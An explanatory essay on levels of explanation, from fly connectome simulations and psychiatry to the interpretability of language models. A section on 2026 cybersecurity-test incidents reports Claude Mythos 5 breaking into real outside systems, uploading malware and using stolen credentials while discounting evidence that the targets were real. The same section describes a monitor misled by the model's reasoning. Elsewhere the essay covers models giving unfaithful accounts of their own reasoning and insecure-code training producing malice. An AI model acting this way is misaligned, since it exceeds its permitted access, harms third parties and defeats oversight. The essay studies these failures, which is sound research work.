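A simulation can produce realistic behaviour even with the wrong wiring. In 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, and released a video of a simulated brain controlling a simulated body. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues responded by posting online the results of a simulation they were already working on, in which the connectome of a nematode worm, with about 300 neurons, makes a fly's body walk. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program by trial and error, to train a second network to translate the worm's signals into movements of the fly's legs. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded that its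 fly was not a full copy. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) similarly criticises later demonstrations, most of which lack a complete loop from sensation to movement.

Minnick and colleagues avoid this problem by training nothing and testing rewired networks under the same rules. Their results therefore give better evidence that a fly's wiring explains some of its behaviour. According to 许, another team at a November 2026 conference presented a model that connects motor neurons to each of the fly's 96 leg muscles, which should leave less to a hand-written rule. But *Connectomes* points out that even a good simulation of this kind reproduces the wiring under assumed dynamics, not the living brain.

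### Reasons and causes

Dennett imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he buys shares in General Motors. In his view, they would miss a real pattern if they failed to see that countless other movements, by other people, would have affected the market in the same way (discussed in Wilkinson, 2014, *Levels and kinds of explanation*).

Wilkinson thinks that explanations in terms of beliefs and desires do more than pick out patterns like this. When we ask why someone did something, we often want to know the person's reasons, and an account of causes at any level doesn't give us those. But facts about causes can rule out an explanation by reasons. If the weather was so bad that no pilot could have saved the plane, the pilot's poor judgement can't explain the crash. Similarly, if someone's low mood is entirely due to an underactive thyroid,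 the loss of a job doesn't explain it, even if losing a job would make the mood understandable.

### Symptoms that cause symptoms

Psychiatrists have often assumed that the symptoms of a mental disorder have a common cause, probably in the brain. On this view, depression causes insomnia, tiredness and low mood much as an infection causes a fever and a cough. In *Brain disorders? Not really* (2019), Denny Borsboom, Angélique Cramer and Annemarie Kalis argue instead that the symptoms cause one another. *A new conception and subsequent taxonomy of clinical psychological problems* gives an example in which stress leads to low mood, then self-reproach, insomnia, tiredness and poor concentration. Depression is then the cluster of symptoms itself. *A network theory of mental disorders* (Jones, Heeren and McNally, 2017) describes the symptoms as parts of the disorder rather than effects of it.

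Borsboom, Cramer and Kalis give three reasons why a network like this would resist reduction to a brain disorder:

- There is no common cause for neuroscientists to find.
- Some of the links depend on what mental states are about. For example, a fear of germs leads to washing because of what the person fears.
- The strength of the links depends partly on culture and surroundings.

"Brain disorders? Not really" suggests that mental disorders are real patterns in Dennett's sense, in which biological and psychological causes affect one another so closely that neither has priority.

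Even if they are right about the network, a reductionist could still try to explain each symptom and each link by what happens in the brain. Much of the link between insomnia and tiredness, for instance, seems to be physiological. The other two reasons are better, but they rule out only a reduction to the brain alone. Whether a piece of paper is money depends on its history and surroundings, and the content of a person's fear may too. A reductionist who included the surroundings in the lower-level description could accept all of this. So the argument counts against calling depression a brain disorder, but not against reductionism about explanation in general.

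It is also uncertain whether the network exists. In *The Small World of Psychopathology* (2011), Borsboom, Cramer and colleagues drew a network of the symptoms in a standard psychiatric manual and found that half of them were connected. Distances between disorders in this network predicted how often two disorders occur together. But the researchers linked two symptoms whenever the manual lists them under the same disorder, so the links are not evidence that one symptom causes another. Other researchers estimate links from correlations between patients' symptoms. Miriam Forbes and colleagues reported in 2017 that networks estimated this way replicate poorly, though Borsboom and others disputed their analysis. A model in which symptoms cause one another can also fit the same correlations as well as a model in which they share a common cause.

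Treating a patient's insomnia could distinguish the two accounts. The other symptoms should stay much the same if depression is the common cause, but some should improve if the symptoms form a network. *Pathways between Child Maltreatment, Psychological Symptoms, and Life Satisfaction* describes treatment as breaking a link in the network, such as the one between poor sleep and low mood.

In 2017 Daniel Freeman and colleagues published a trial of online therapy for insomnia in 3,755 university students. The therapy improved their sleep and, to a lesser extent, reduced depression, paranoia and hallucinations. This supports the network view, but therapy for insomnia may also improve mood directly, and depression questionnaires usually include questions about sleep. The philosopher Markus Eronen argues that psychological interventions generally have this problem, because they rarely change only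 one psychological variable.

Even a successful network would not show that psychology is the best level for explaining depression. According to *Clusters, lines and webs*, networks can include biological and social factors as well as symptoms. If a gene or an unpaid debt affects someone's sleep in a way that the other symptoms don't account for, it belongs in the explanation too.

### When people learn the rule

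In economics, one higher-level explanation seemed to work and then failed. In 1958 A. W. Phillips showed that British wages had tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. Economists soon found a similar link between inflation and unemployment in the United States, and many thought governments could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. Robert Lucas explained what was wrong with this idea in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976).

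Suppose that unemployment depends on how far inflation differs from what people expected:

u = 5 − 0.5(π − πᵉ),

where u is the unemployment rate, π is inflation and πᵉ is expected inflation, all in per cent. When prices rise faster than firms expected, each firm thinks that demand for its own product has gone up, and hires more people.

1. For years, inflation varies at random between 0 and 4 per cent. People expect 2 per cent, so an economist who looks at the records finds that u = 6 − 0.5π. This rule forecasts unemployment perfectly.
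2. The government uses the rule and raises inflation to 6 per cent, hoping to bring unemployment down to 3 per cent. In the first year it succeeds, because people still expect 2 per cent.
3. People come to expect 6 per cent. Unemployment returns to 5 per cent, and inflation stays at 6 per cent. To get unemployment down to 3 per cent again, the government would now need inflation of 10 per cent.

Something like this seems to have happened in the United States. In 1969 inflation was about 5.5 per cent and unemployment was 3.5 per cent. By 1975 both had risen, inflation to about 9 per cent and unemployment to 8.5 per cent. The price of oil had also risen sharply, so the history is not a clean test.

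Lucas's argument applies to any rule that summarises how people behaved under one policy. Their decisions depend on what they expect, and a new policy gives them reason to expect something else. He pointed out that a model's success at short-term forecasting is therefore little evidence that it can predict the effects of a policy change.

Suppose forecasters and a government both ask why unemployment was 4 per cent last year rather than 5, when inflation was 4 per cent and people expected 2. One answer is "because inflation was 4 per cent rather than 2", and another is "because inflation was two points higher than people expected". The second answer describes better what unemployment depends on, whoever is asking, because the first wrongly suggests that 4 per cent inflation would have lowered unemployment even if everyone had expected it. A pragmatist might say that the first answer is still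 good for forecasters and bad only for governments. On Kinney's account it is better for forecasters, since information about expectations is worth nothing to them while expectations stay the same. But the first answer was already faulty before the government tried to use the rule and exposed the fault.

The rule is a coarse-graining that groups together all states of the economy with the same inflation, including states in which people expect different things. This works as long as expectations stay the same. A higher-level explanation holds unless a detail it ignores changes and the change alters the effect. With the adder, for example, if someone runs the chip faster than its transistors can switch, the sums come out wrong, and an explanation of the errors has to mention the transistors.

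How low a level an explanation must reach depends on which detail has changed. To repair the rule about inflation, economists had to consider people's expectations, but not their neurons. Lucas recommended models based on people's aims and how they form expectations, which he thought a change of policy would not alter. Many economists concluded that explanations of the whole economy must be based on individuals' decisions.

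However, models with such foundations are not always more reliable. Many represent the whole population by one typical person, but Alan Kirman objected in 1992 that a group of rational people need not behave like one rational person. In 2003, Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer compared models in which people look ahead with models that rely on past patterns, and found that some forward-looking models were less stable when policy changed.

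## What each level of description explains about a trained model

A language model is a neural network that processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every possible next token. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Researchers can read every number involved, but billions of numbers don't explain why the model gave one answer rather than another.

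To explain a trained model's behaviour, researchers look for features and circuits. A feature is a pattern of activations that they think represents something, such as Texas or a number ending in 9. Features usually spread across many neurons, and researchers find them with tools such as sparse autoencoders. A circuit is a set of connected parts, usually features, that carries out one piece of the network's behaviour. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes circuits as parts of the pathway from the words that go into Claude to the words that come out.

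*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

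### Seven levels

| Level | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | What would the network compute for any given input? | Which weights matter to an answer, and what they do |
| Activations | What did the network compute this time? | What the numbers stand for, and what other inputs would produce |
| Features and circuits | Which concepts led to this answer, and how did they combine? | Whatever the chosen features fail to capture |
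| Procedures | By what steps does the model get from a problem to an answer? | The parts that carry out the steps |
| Traits and beliefs | What is the model likely to do in a new situation? | How the network produces that behaviour |
| Training | Why does the network have these weights rather than others? | What the weights do with a particular input |
| Setting of use | What did the instructions, tools and permissions make possible? | Why another model would act differently in the same setting |

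These levels do not form a single hierarchy. The weights and the input together determine the activations and any circuit at work on that input. A trait such as recklessness depends on how the network would respond to many inputs, so nobody can identify it from a single run. Training affects an answer only through the weights it produced, since two networks with identical weights respond alike whatever their histories. The setting of use lies outside the network.

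### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model completes "calc: 36+59=". They built a stand-in for the model, in which 30 million features replace many of its neurons, and calculated how strongly the active features affected one another and the answer. After dropping the weak connections and grouping similar features by hand, they found two paths:

1. One path estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds one for "the sum is near 92".
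2. The other path fixes the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed one that works like an entry in an addition table, which feeds one for "the sum ends in 5".
3. The two results together favour 95. The estimate can be quite rough, because 95 is the only number between 90 and 100 that ends in 5.

The last-digit path explains why the model answered 95 rather than 94, which is also near 92. The estimate path explains why it answered 95 rather than 45, which also ends in 5.

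When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They also traced how it produced 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain the mismatch by saying that the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, while a separate process of adjustment made it good at adding.

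The model's reply correctly explains why 36 and 59 add up to 95. It is also right that the model combines the 6 and the 9, since the network has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits. But it is wrong about how the model got the first digit.

The two accounts predict different answers if someone replaces the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" with one for "ends in 6 plus ends in 0". A machine that carries would have nothing to carry and would answer 86, while one that picks a number near 92 ending in 6 would answer 96.

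In a related test, Lindsey and colleagues found the same addition feature active when the model completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. This confirms that the feature fixes the last digit, but it can't rule out that the feature also affects carrying, because 9 + 6 and 9 + 9 both carry a 1.

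At Marr's top level, the model answers 95 because it adds, as a cash register does. This explanation leaves out the two paths, which matter to anyone asking how the model adds or what would happen if part of it failed.

The circuit account is incomplete too. The stand-in copies the real model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, but doesn't explain them. The researchers also say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They don't know how the model recognises that a journal citation requires addition.

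### A workspace of concepts

In July 2026 Anthropic researchers published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes Claude at a level between features and thoughts. The title refers to global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that most of the brain's processes run separately and without awareness but share a small store of information. Information that enters the store becomes available for speech, planning and reasoning.

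The researchers looked for something similar with a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. At each layer, a language model keeps a list of numbers, h, for each token it has read. The lens turns h into words:

1. The researchers calculate how a small change to h at a given layer would change the numbers in the last layer, for that token and for later ones.
2. They average these effects over a thousand texts, which gives a table of numbers J for that layer.
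3. They apply J to the h from a new text, rescale the result and multiply it by W, the table the model itself uses to turn its last layer into scores for tokens:

scores = W · norm(J h)

The highest-scoring tokens are those that h would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, now or later. Averaging removes effects specific to one text. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that they can build from a few of these word directions, usually no more than 25.

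Given "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detects it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 70 per cent of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

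One swap can affect many tasks. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But only 76 of 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers worked, rising to 101 at double strength. Swapping numbers worked poorly, perhaps because the model handles small numbers outside the workspace or because the lens has the wrong directions for them.

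The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in activations, but some behaviour depends heavily on it. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The passage's language affects both responses, but in different ways, and "because the J-space contained 'Spanish'" explains only the model's original choice of author.

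Suppressing the most active J-space directions brought the score on two-step questions close to zero, but left the model about as good as before at classifying sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions. It also hurt arithmetic less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly.

### Refinements and objections

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which an outside researcher wrote at Anthropic's request, reports that the main results also hold for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The reviewer accepts that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, but is less sure about the finer details and expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce false positives. The review also points out that the lens reveals variables, not how the model computes them. For example, when Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then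 42, then 49 at successively later layers. This is good evidence about the order of the steps, but it doesn't show whether the model got 21 by carrying, estimating or some other method.

Later versions of the lens reduce its errors. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate table for each and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. It also uses a cleaner way of tracing effects back through the layers, taken from another refinement, the R-lens. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens.

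Better readings may still not show which role each concept plays. "The clerk reported the manager" and "the manager reported the clerk" involve the same concepts in different roles. *A Bag of Concepts* (2026) describes experiments that tested whether changing the workspace would change how the model assigned roles. On two of three models, the changes slightly affected what the model said about the roles, but not the roles it actually used. A safety monitor that relied on the lens could therefore miss the difference between a harmless situation and a dangerous one that involves the same concepts.

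Some decisions also seem to bypass the workspace. In one task in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a model gave an accepting answer about 47 per cent of the time. Swapping in different workspace contents left the rate between 45 and 47 per cent, while swapping everything else brought it to zero. This fits the July results, which also found that much of the model's processing takes place outside the workspace, so researchers have to test, task by task, whether a concept they read in it explains the model's behaviour.

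Bergmann (2026), in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*, notes that many people took the work as a claim that Claude is conscious. The researchers claim only that the J-space does some of the same jobs as a workspace in the brain, and take no position on whether the model experiences anything. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two leading workspace theorists, go further and equate being conscious of something with having it in the workspace. In their view, a conscious machine would need both a workspace and a way to monitor itself, and they welcome the J-space as an analogue of the workspace. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still lists the existence of a global workspace in bare language models as debated.

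### Does a model have beliefs?

Dennett distinguished three stances for predicting what a system will do. Someone playing against a chess computer could take the physical stance and trace the currents in its chips, or take the design stance and work out what its program is built to do. They could also take the intentional stance and assume that the computer wants to win, knows the rules and will choose a sensible move. The intentional stance leaves out almost everything about the machine, but it is the only one a human player can use during a game. Dennett thought that if this stance predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system really does have beliefs and desires.

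For a language model, descriptions of weights and activations belong to the physical stance. Descriptions of circuits and procedures belong to the design stance, although training rather than an engineer produced the design. From the intentional stance, we would expect the model to answer 95 because it can add and is trying to help. We would also expect it to describe its method truthfully, but that prediction is wrong.

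Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest in *The Persona Selection Model* that a network learns to simulate many kinds of character as it learns to predict text, because predicting what someone in a story will say requires modelling what that person wants and thinks. Further training then refines one character, the Assistant, which users talk to. On this view, it makes sense to credit the Assistant with beliefs, much as readers do with characters in a novel, though it may be a mistake to credit the network with them.

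The persona model helps explain some strange effects of training. For example, networks trained to write insecure code may start expressing a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who slips flaws into code is more likely to be malicious, so this training makes the Assistant more like a malicious person. If the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, writing it is no longer a sign of malice, and the wider effect disappears. The model also fits the claim to have carried the 1, which is what a person would normally say. Marks and colleagues don't know how complete the account is, and they leave open whether the network might have aims of its own behind the character.

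Critics object that a network's output depends on which words are likely to come next, not on what is true. Murray Shanahan made this argument in *Talking about Large Language Models* (2022), where he held that a bare language model cannot have beliefs in the full sense because it cannot check its words against the world. This objection is weaker against current models that use tools and receive results, but these models still have to respond to the results in the right way. Another objection is that beliefs should be stable. In 2023 Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested methods meant to read a model's beliefs from its activations and found that the methods often failed on sentences containing "not".

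Attributing the beliefs to a character also makes it unclear how they explain what an AI system does, such as sending an email, since a fictional character cannot act in the world. Defenders of the persona model can reply that the character's traits summarise how the network will behave. If so, "the model believes that p" is a good explanation to the extent that one stable state affects many of the model's answers and actions and passes Woodward's irrelevance test. The same model could meet these conditions for one belief but not for another.

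### A physics of training

Facts about training answer a different question, namely why a network came to have such circuits or traits. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a theory of this process is emerging, and propose to call it learning mechanics. They observe that researchers already know the exact law by which a network changes. In its simplest form, each step of training replaces the weights θ with

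θ − η∇L(θ),

where L measures the network's errors, ∇L(θ) is the direction in which they grow fastest and η sets the size of the step. Researchers can also record every weight at every step. The obstacle is complexity rather than secrecy, because billions of weights affect one another and nobody has a simple description of the data.

Simon and colleagues offer five kinds of evidence for their view:

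- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, as physicists can solve the hydrogen atom.
- Learning becomes easier to analyse in certain limits, such as a network of infinite width.
- Simple laws describe some overall quantities, such as how errors fall as networks and datasets grow.
- Researchers can separate the effects of some training settings, such as step size, from the rest of the process.
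- Different networks trained on different tasks often develop similar behaviour and similar internal representations.

They want the theory to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. They want a comprehensive theory to have "the right level of resolution", and they compare one that described everything to a map as large as the world. So even researchers who have the detailed law and all the data are looking for a coarser account.

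Simon and colleagues admit that theory still plays little part in practice, where people find most methods by trial and error. They hope learning mechanics will be to mechanistic interpretability what physics is to biology. If so, it might explain why a larger network makes fewer errors, but we would still need a circuit to explain how Haiku adds 36 and 59. The comparison with physics is limited because a small part of the training data, unlike a few molecules in a gas, can noticeably change how the whole model behaves.

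### When models broke into real systems

In 2026 Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

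Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. It suggested that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that covered a fourth incident and withdrew the confident claim about belief. This assessment gives several explanations, each answering a different question and pointing to a different remedy.

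| Question | Answer | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the models reach real systems rather than simulated ones? | Someone had misconfigured the test | Isolate tests and set requirements for the firms that build them |
| Why did Mythos 5 carry on rather than stop? | It discounted evidence that the systems were real, and was reckless in pursuing its task | Test for these traits, and watch what models do as well as what they write |
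| Why was Mythos 5 more prone to this than later models? | Its training lacked some tasks that reward respect for limits | Add such tasks, and repair tasks that reward cheating |

These answers are compatible. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. But the setting can't explain why models differ. In simulated versions of one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. This kind of behaviour can also occur without a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it still took unauthorised actions.

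The explanations "it believed that it was in a simulation" and "it discounted the evidence in order to finish its task" compete because both are psychological accounts of why Mythos 5 carried on. To test them, the researchers showed fresh copies of the model each result it had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies classified 79 per cent of the results as coming from real systems, whereas during the incident the model had clearly described only 1 per cent that way in its written reasoning.

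They also edited the record to make the systems look more obviously real, then reran the model from the edited point. At one such point, the edit raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model went ahead in about 45 per cent of runs either way. An unambiguous statement that the target was real did stop it from publishing the software by its original route. The model's stated view of its surroundings therefore explains less of its behaviour than the July account suggested.

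The model's answers also varied with how the researchers asked. It admitted possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers normally and 27 per cent when the researchers described the question as a private note. Tools that turn activations into words found signs that the systems were real at 44 of the 234 steps where the model called them simulated. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because these tools can produce false explanations.

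A belief may explain more about another model in the incidents, an unreleased research model. It stopped in every run when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that its surroundings were real, and in none when the statement was that its surroundings were simulated.

The choice of level also affected monitoring. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it also read the model's reasoning, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half.

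Anthropic looked for a cause in training and found no single one. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without tasks that rewarded accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle made success impossible. It released the version without them, partly because employees found it more usable, and now calls leaving those tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it with a wider set of such tasks. This version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The result helps to explain why Mythos 5 was prone to argue away evidence, but not why it did so at a particular step of this test.

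## Does a neural network have one correct breakdown into parts?

To trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, Lindsey and colleagues used a stand-in model with 30 million features. A stand-in of another size would have had different features, and perhaps a different circuit for the same sum. Researchers can be wrong about a network's parts if there is one correct list of them, as early anatomists were wrong about the heart. But if several lists are equally correct, researchers need more than facts about the network to choose one.

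### An explanation waiting to be read

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the first possibility. A network that does well on new data must have picked up regularities from its training data, and they think those regularities leave structure inside it. Like Dennett, they take structure to mean that a shorter description is possible. A zip file is shorter than the original but doesn't help anyone understand the contents, so they count only compressions that give understanding.

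They argue that a model's behaviour has a unique ideal explanation in terms of the structures it has learned, which they call its "ur-explanation". A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that the values it gives for each layer match the network's activations at that layer. This is stricter than requiring only the right output. Haiku's claim to have carried the 1 leads to the correct answer, 95, but doesn't match its intermediate activations.

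Ayonrinde and Jaburi also state a "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms such networks learn. This is a separate question from whether a network has only one correct breakdown, since people could be unable to understand the only correct one, or able to understand several.

Their definition rules out many explanations but still leaves more than one. The complete list of weights, together with the arithmetic, matches every activation exactly, but nobody would accept it as the explanation they were looking for. A shorter account will match less closely, so someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for brevity, which is the choice Dennett faced with his noisy stripes.

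*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) rejects the search for a "One True Decomposition". Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without treating any one of these as the true level of mechanism. It argues that researchers should likewise judge a breakdown of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. One breakdown might be best for controlling outputs and another for detecting deception.

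The comparison with biology is weaker evidence against a single correct breakdown than it seems. A heart consists of cells and cells consist of molecules, so the three descriptions are nested and a realist can accept them all. The claim that there is one correct breakdown is in doubt only if two breakdowns at about the same level cut across each other and neither is a coarser version of the other. Williams and colleagues offer a possible example. Tools that extract features produce more or fewer of them depending on the experimenter's settings, and there is no agreed basis for choosing among the results.

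### Intervene first or simplify first

To find out whether a breakdown is correct at all, researchers often use causal abstraction, a formal test that Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks. It compares the network with a simple model of what the network does. A map f turns states of the network into states of the model, and each intervention i on the network has a counterpart i* on the model. The model is a causal abstraction of the network if

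f(N_i(x)) = M_i*(f(x))

for every input x and every intervention in the set under test. Here N_i is the network with the intervention and M_i* is the model with its counterpart. In words, intervening on the network and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying and then intervening.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we think it first stores the sum of the first two and then adds the third.

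1. Run the network on 4, 5, 6 and copy the activations that we think hold the stored sum. In the model, this sum is 9.
2. Run the network on 1, 2, 3, where the stored sum should be 3.
3. Partway through, overwrite those activations with the copied ones and let the network finish.
4. The model predicts 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also gives 12, it has passed this test.

Passing the test once proves little, because with these inputs the answer would also be 12 if the activations held the sum of the last two numbers (1 + 11) or the sum of the first and third (10 + 2). Copying the activations from a run on 4, 0, 0 separates the three hypotheses.

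| Copied from a run on | Output if the activations hold first + second | Second + third | First + third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4, 0, 0 | 7 | 1 | 6 |

Researchers therefore make many swaps and report the share in which the network's output matches the model's prediction.

The network need not store the sum in a single neuron. Let S be the sum of the first two numbers and c the third. Suppose one neuron holds S + c and another holds S − c. Neither holds S, but half their total equals S. To change S from 3 to 9 while c stays at 3, we raise both neurons by 6, from 6 and 0 to 12 and 6. Geiger and colleagues later published a method that searches for such combinations automatically. In 2023 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues applied an extended version to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on the task of determining whether a price lay between two limits. They found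 that Alpaca's behaviour fits a model with two yes-or-no variables.

This test meets the requirements of Woodward's account of explanation. It uses interventions, and a grouping fails if details it ignores would change the result. Williams and colleagues think the framework supports pluralism, since descriptions at different levels can all pass.

### Eighty-five circuits for one task

In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues asked how many explanations of a network can pass the tests used to judge them. They used networks small enough to check every candidate. One task was XOR, where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Their first strategy was to find a part of the network that does the task by itself and then work out what it computes. Their second was to start with a possible algorithm and look for activations that carry it out.

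Neither strategy led to a single answer. In one small XOR network, 85 different circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and each could be read as a set of logic gates in more than 500 ways on average. With the second strategy, more than one algorithm fitted the same network, and the same algorithm could be matched to more than one place in it.

The 85 circuits are the less worrying part of this for a realist, who can say that a circuit's ability to do the job alone doesn't show that the rest of the network was idle. A plane that can fly on either of its two engines contains two "circuits" that keep it in the air, or three if we count the pair. But these don't give three equally good accounts of a flight on which both engines were running. A network that computes something twice has spare circuits in the same way.

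The many interpretations of each circuit are harder to dismiss. Some differ only in their labels, since swapping which of a neuron's values means "true" turns an AND gate into its negation. But others differ in their intermediate steps. XOR, for example, can be "either, and not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". It has only four possible inputs, so there are few cases where two interpretations could disagree. Larger tasks have more such cases, but also far more candidate interpretations, too many to enumerate. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether uniqueness matters, and suggest that it may be enough for an explanation to predict how the network behaves and help people change it.

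### When the map does the work

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit what kind of map f can be. Most researchers use linear maps, which only multiply activations by fixed numbers and add the results. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that without some such limit the test is uninformative because, under assumptions they consider reasonable, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm.

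The three-number adder shows how this can happen. Its activations halfway through will almost certainly be different for every set of inputs. An unrestricted map can recover the inputs from those activations, then compute their sum, their product or anything else. When someone replaces the computed value, the map can run in reverse to produce activations that make the network give the predicted output. The network then passes the test even though the map did the calculation.

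Sutter and colleagues showed the same thing in practice with language models whose weights were still random. The task was to complete a sentence in which two people go somewhere and one gives something to the other, by naming the recipient. An untrained model can't do this, yet with sufficiently flexible maps, 100 per cent of the swaps gave the result the algorithm predicted.

Hilary Putnam raised a version of this problem in 1988, when he argued that any ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton. Two years later, John Searle said that the wall behind him implemented the word processor WordStar. The usual reply is that, to implement the program, the wall would also have to respond in the right way if the program's state had been different. Causal abstraction includes that requirement, but Sutter and colleagues show that it isn't enough. The gap resembles Franklin-Hall's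 variables problem, in which a test of explanations accepts whatever variables we give it.

Linear maps are too simple to do much of the calculation themselves, so when one succeeds, its success is evidence about the network. But a network may not store everything linearly. Networks that learn addition on a clock face place each number at a point on a circle. A linear map can find the point's two coordinates, but it can't turn them into the number. If researchers allow more flexible maps for such cases, they have to decide how much flexibility is too much, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to do that.

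The experiment suggests a partial answer. A network with random weights contains no procedure for working out who received a drink, so any procedure found there must come from the map used to find it. Researchers can run the same search on an untrained copy of their network and discount whatever they find in both, much as Minnick and colleagues compared the fly's wiring with shuffled wiring. This check rules out maps that are too powerful, regardless of what the explanation is for, though several other maps may remain.

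### Features that split

Modern language models are too large for this kind of enumeration, and researchers usually don't have an algorithm in mind to start with. Many train a sparse autoencoder to get a list of candidate parts. The idea is that a network handles more concepts than it has numbers to store them in.

A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction. For example, two numbers define a point on a flat sheet, where we can draw three arrows from the centre, 120 degrees apart, for concepts A, B and C. If only A is present, the point lies along A's arrow. Its values along the other two arrows are negative, so ignoring negative values gives the right answer. If A and B are both present, the value along each of their arrows is halved. If all three are present, they cancel out. This scheme, which researchers call superposition, works as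 long as few concepts are present at once.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the arrows from the points. It is a small network, trained separately, that takes in a list of activations x and works in three steps:

1. It computes a much longer list, z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), where W₁ and b₁ are numbers set by training and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each entry of z is a candidate feature.
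2. It tries to rebuild the original list from the features: x̂ = W₂z + b₂. Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction, usually with its length fixed at 1.
3. Training adjusts all these numbers to keep |x − x̂|² + λΣzᵢ small. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x. The second penalises active features, so that most entries of z are zero for any given text.

Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name.

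The penalty on active features can determine how an autoencoder divides a network's activations into parts. Suppose a network stores ten colours and ten shapes, each as a direction of length 1, with every colour at right angles to every shape. An autoencoder could learn twenty features, one for each colour and each shape. A red square then activates two features, each with strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. The autoencoder could instead learn a hundred features, one for each combination, such as "red square" or "blue triangle". A red square then activates only one feature, with strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.4λ. Both versions reconstruct the activations perfectly. Training will tend to find the separate colours and shapes if the autoencoder has only twenty features, but the penalty favours the pairs if it has a hundred, even though the network is the same.

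In 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2 small, an early language model. They first moved features from a large autoencoder into a smaller one. Some could stand in for features already there, but others improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder had been incomplete. They also trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. Its 2,304 features could partly rebuild 49,152 directions, typically using about four for each, which suggests that the features of the first autoencoder were not basic units. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into features that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

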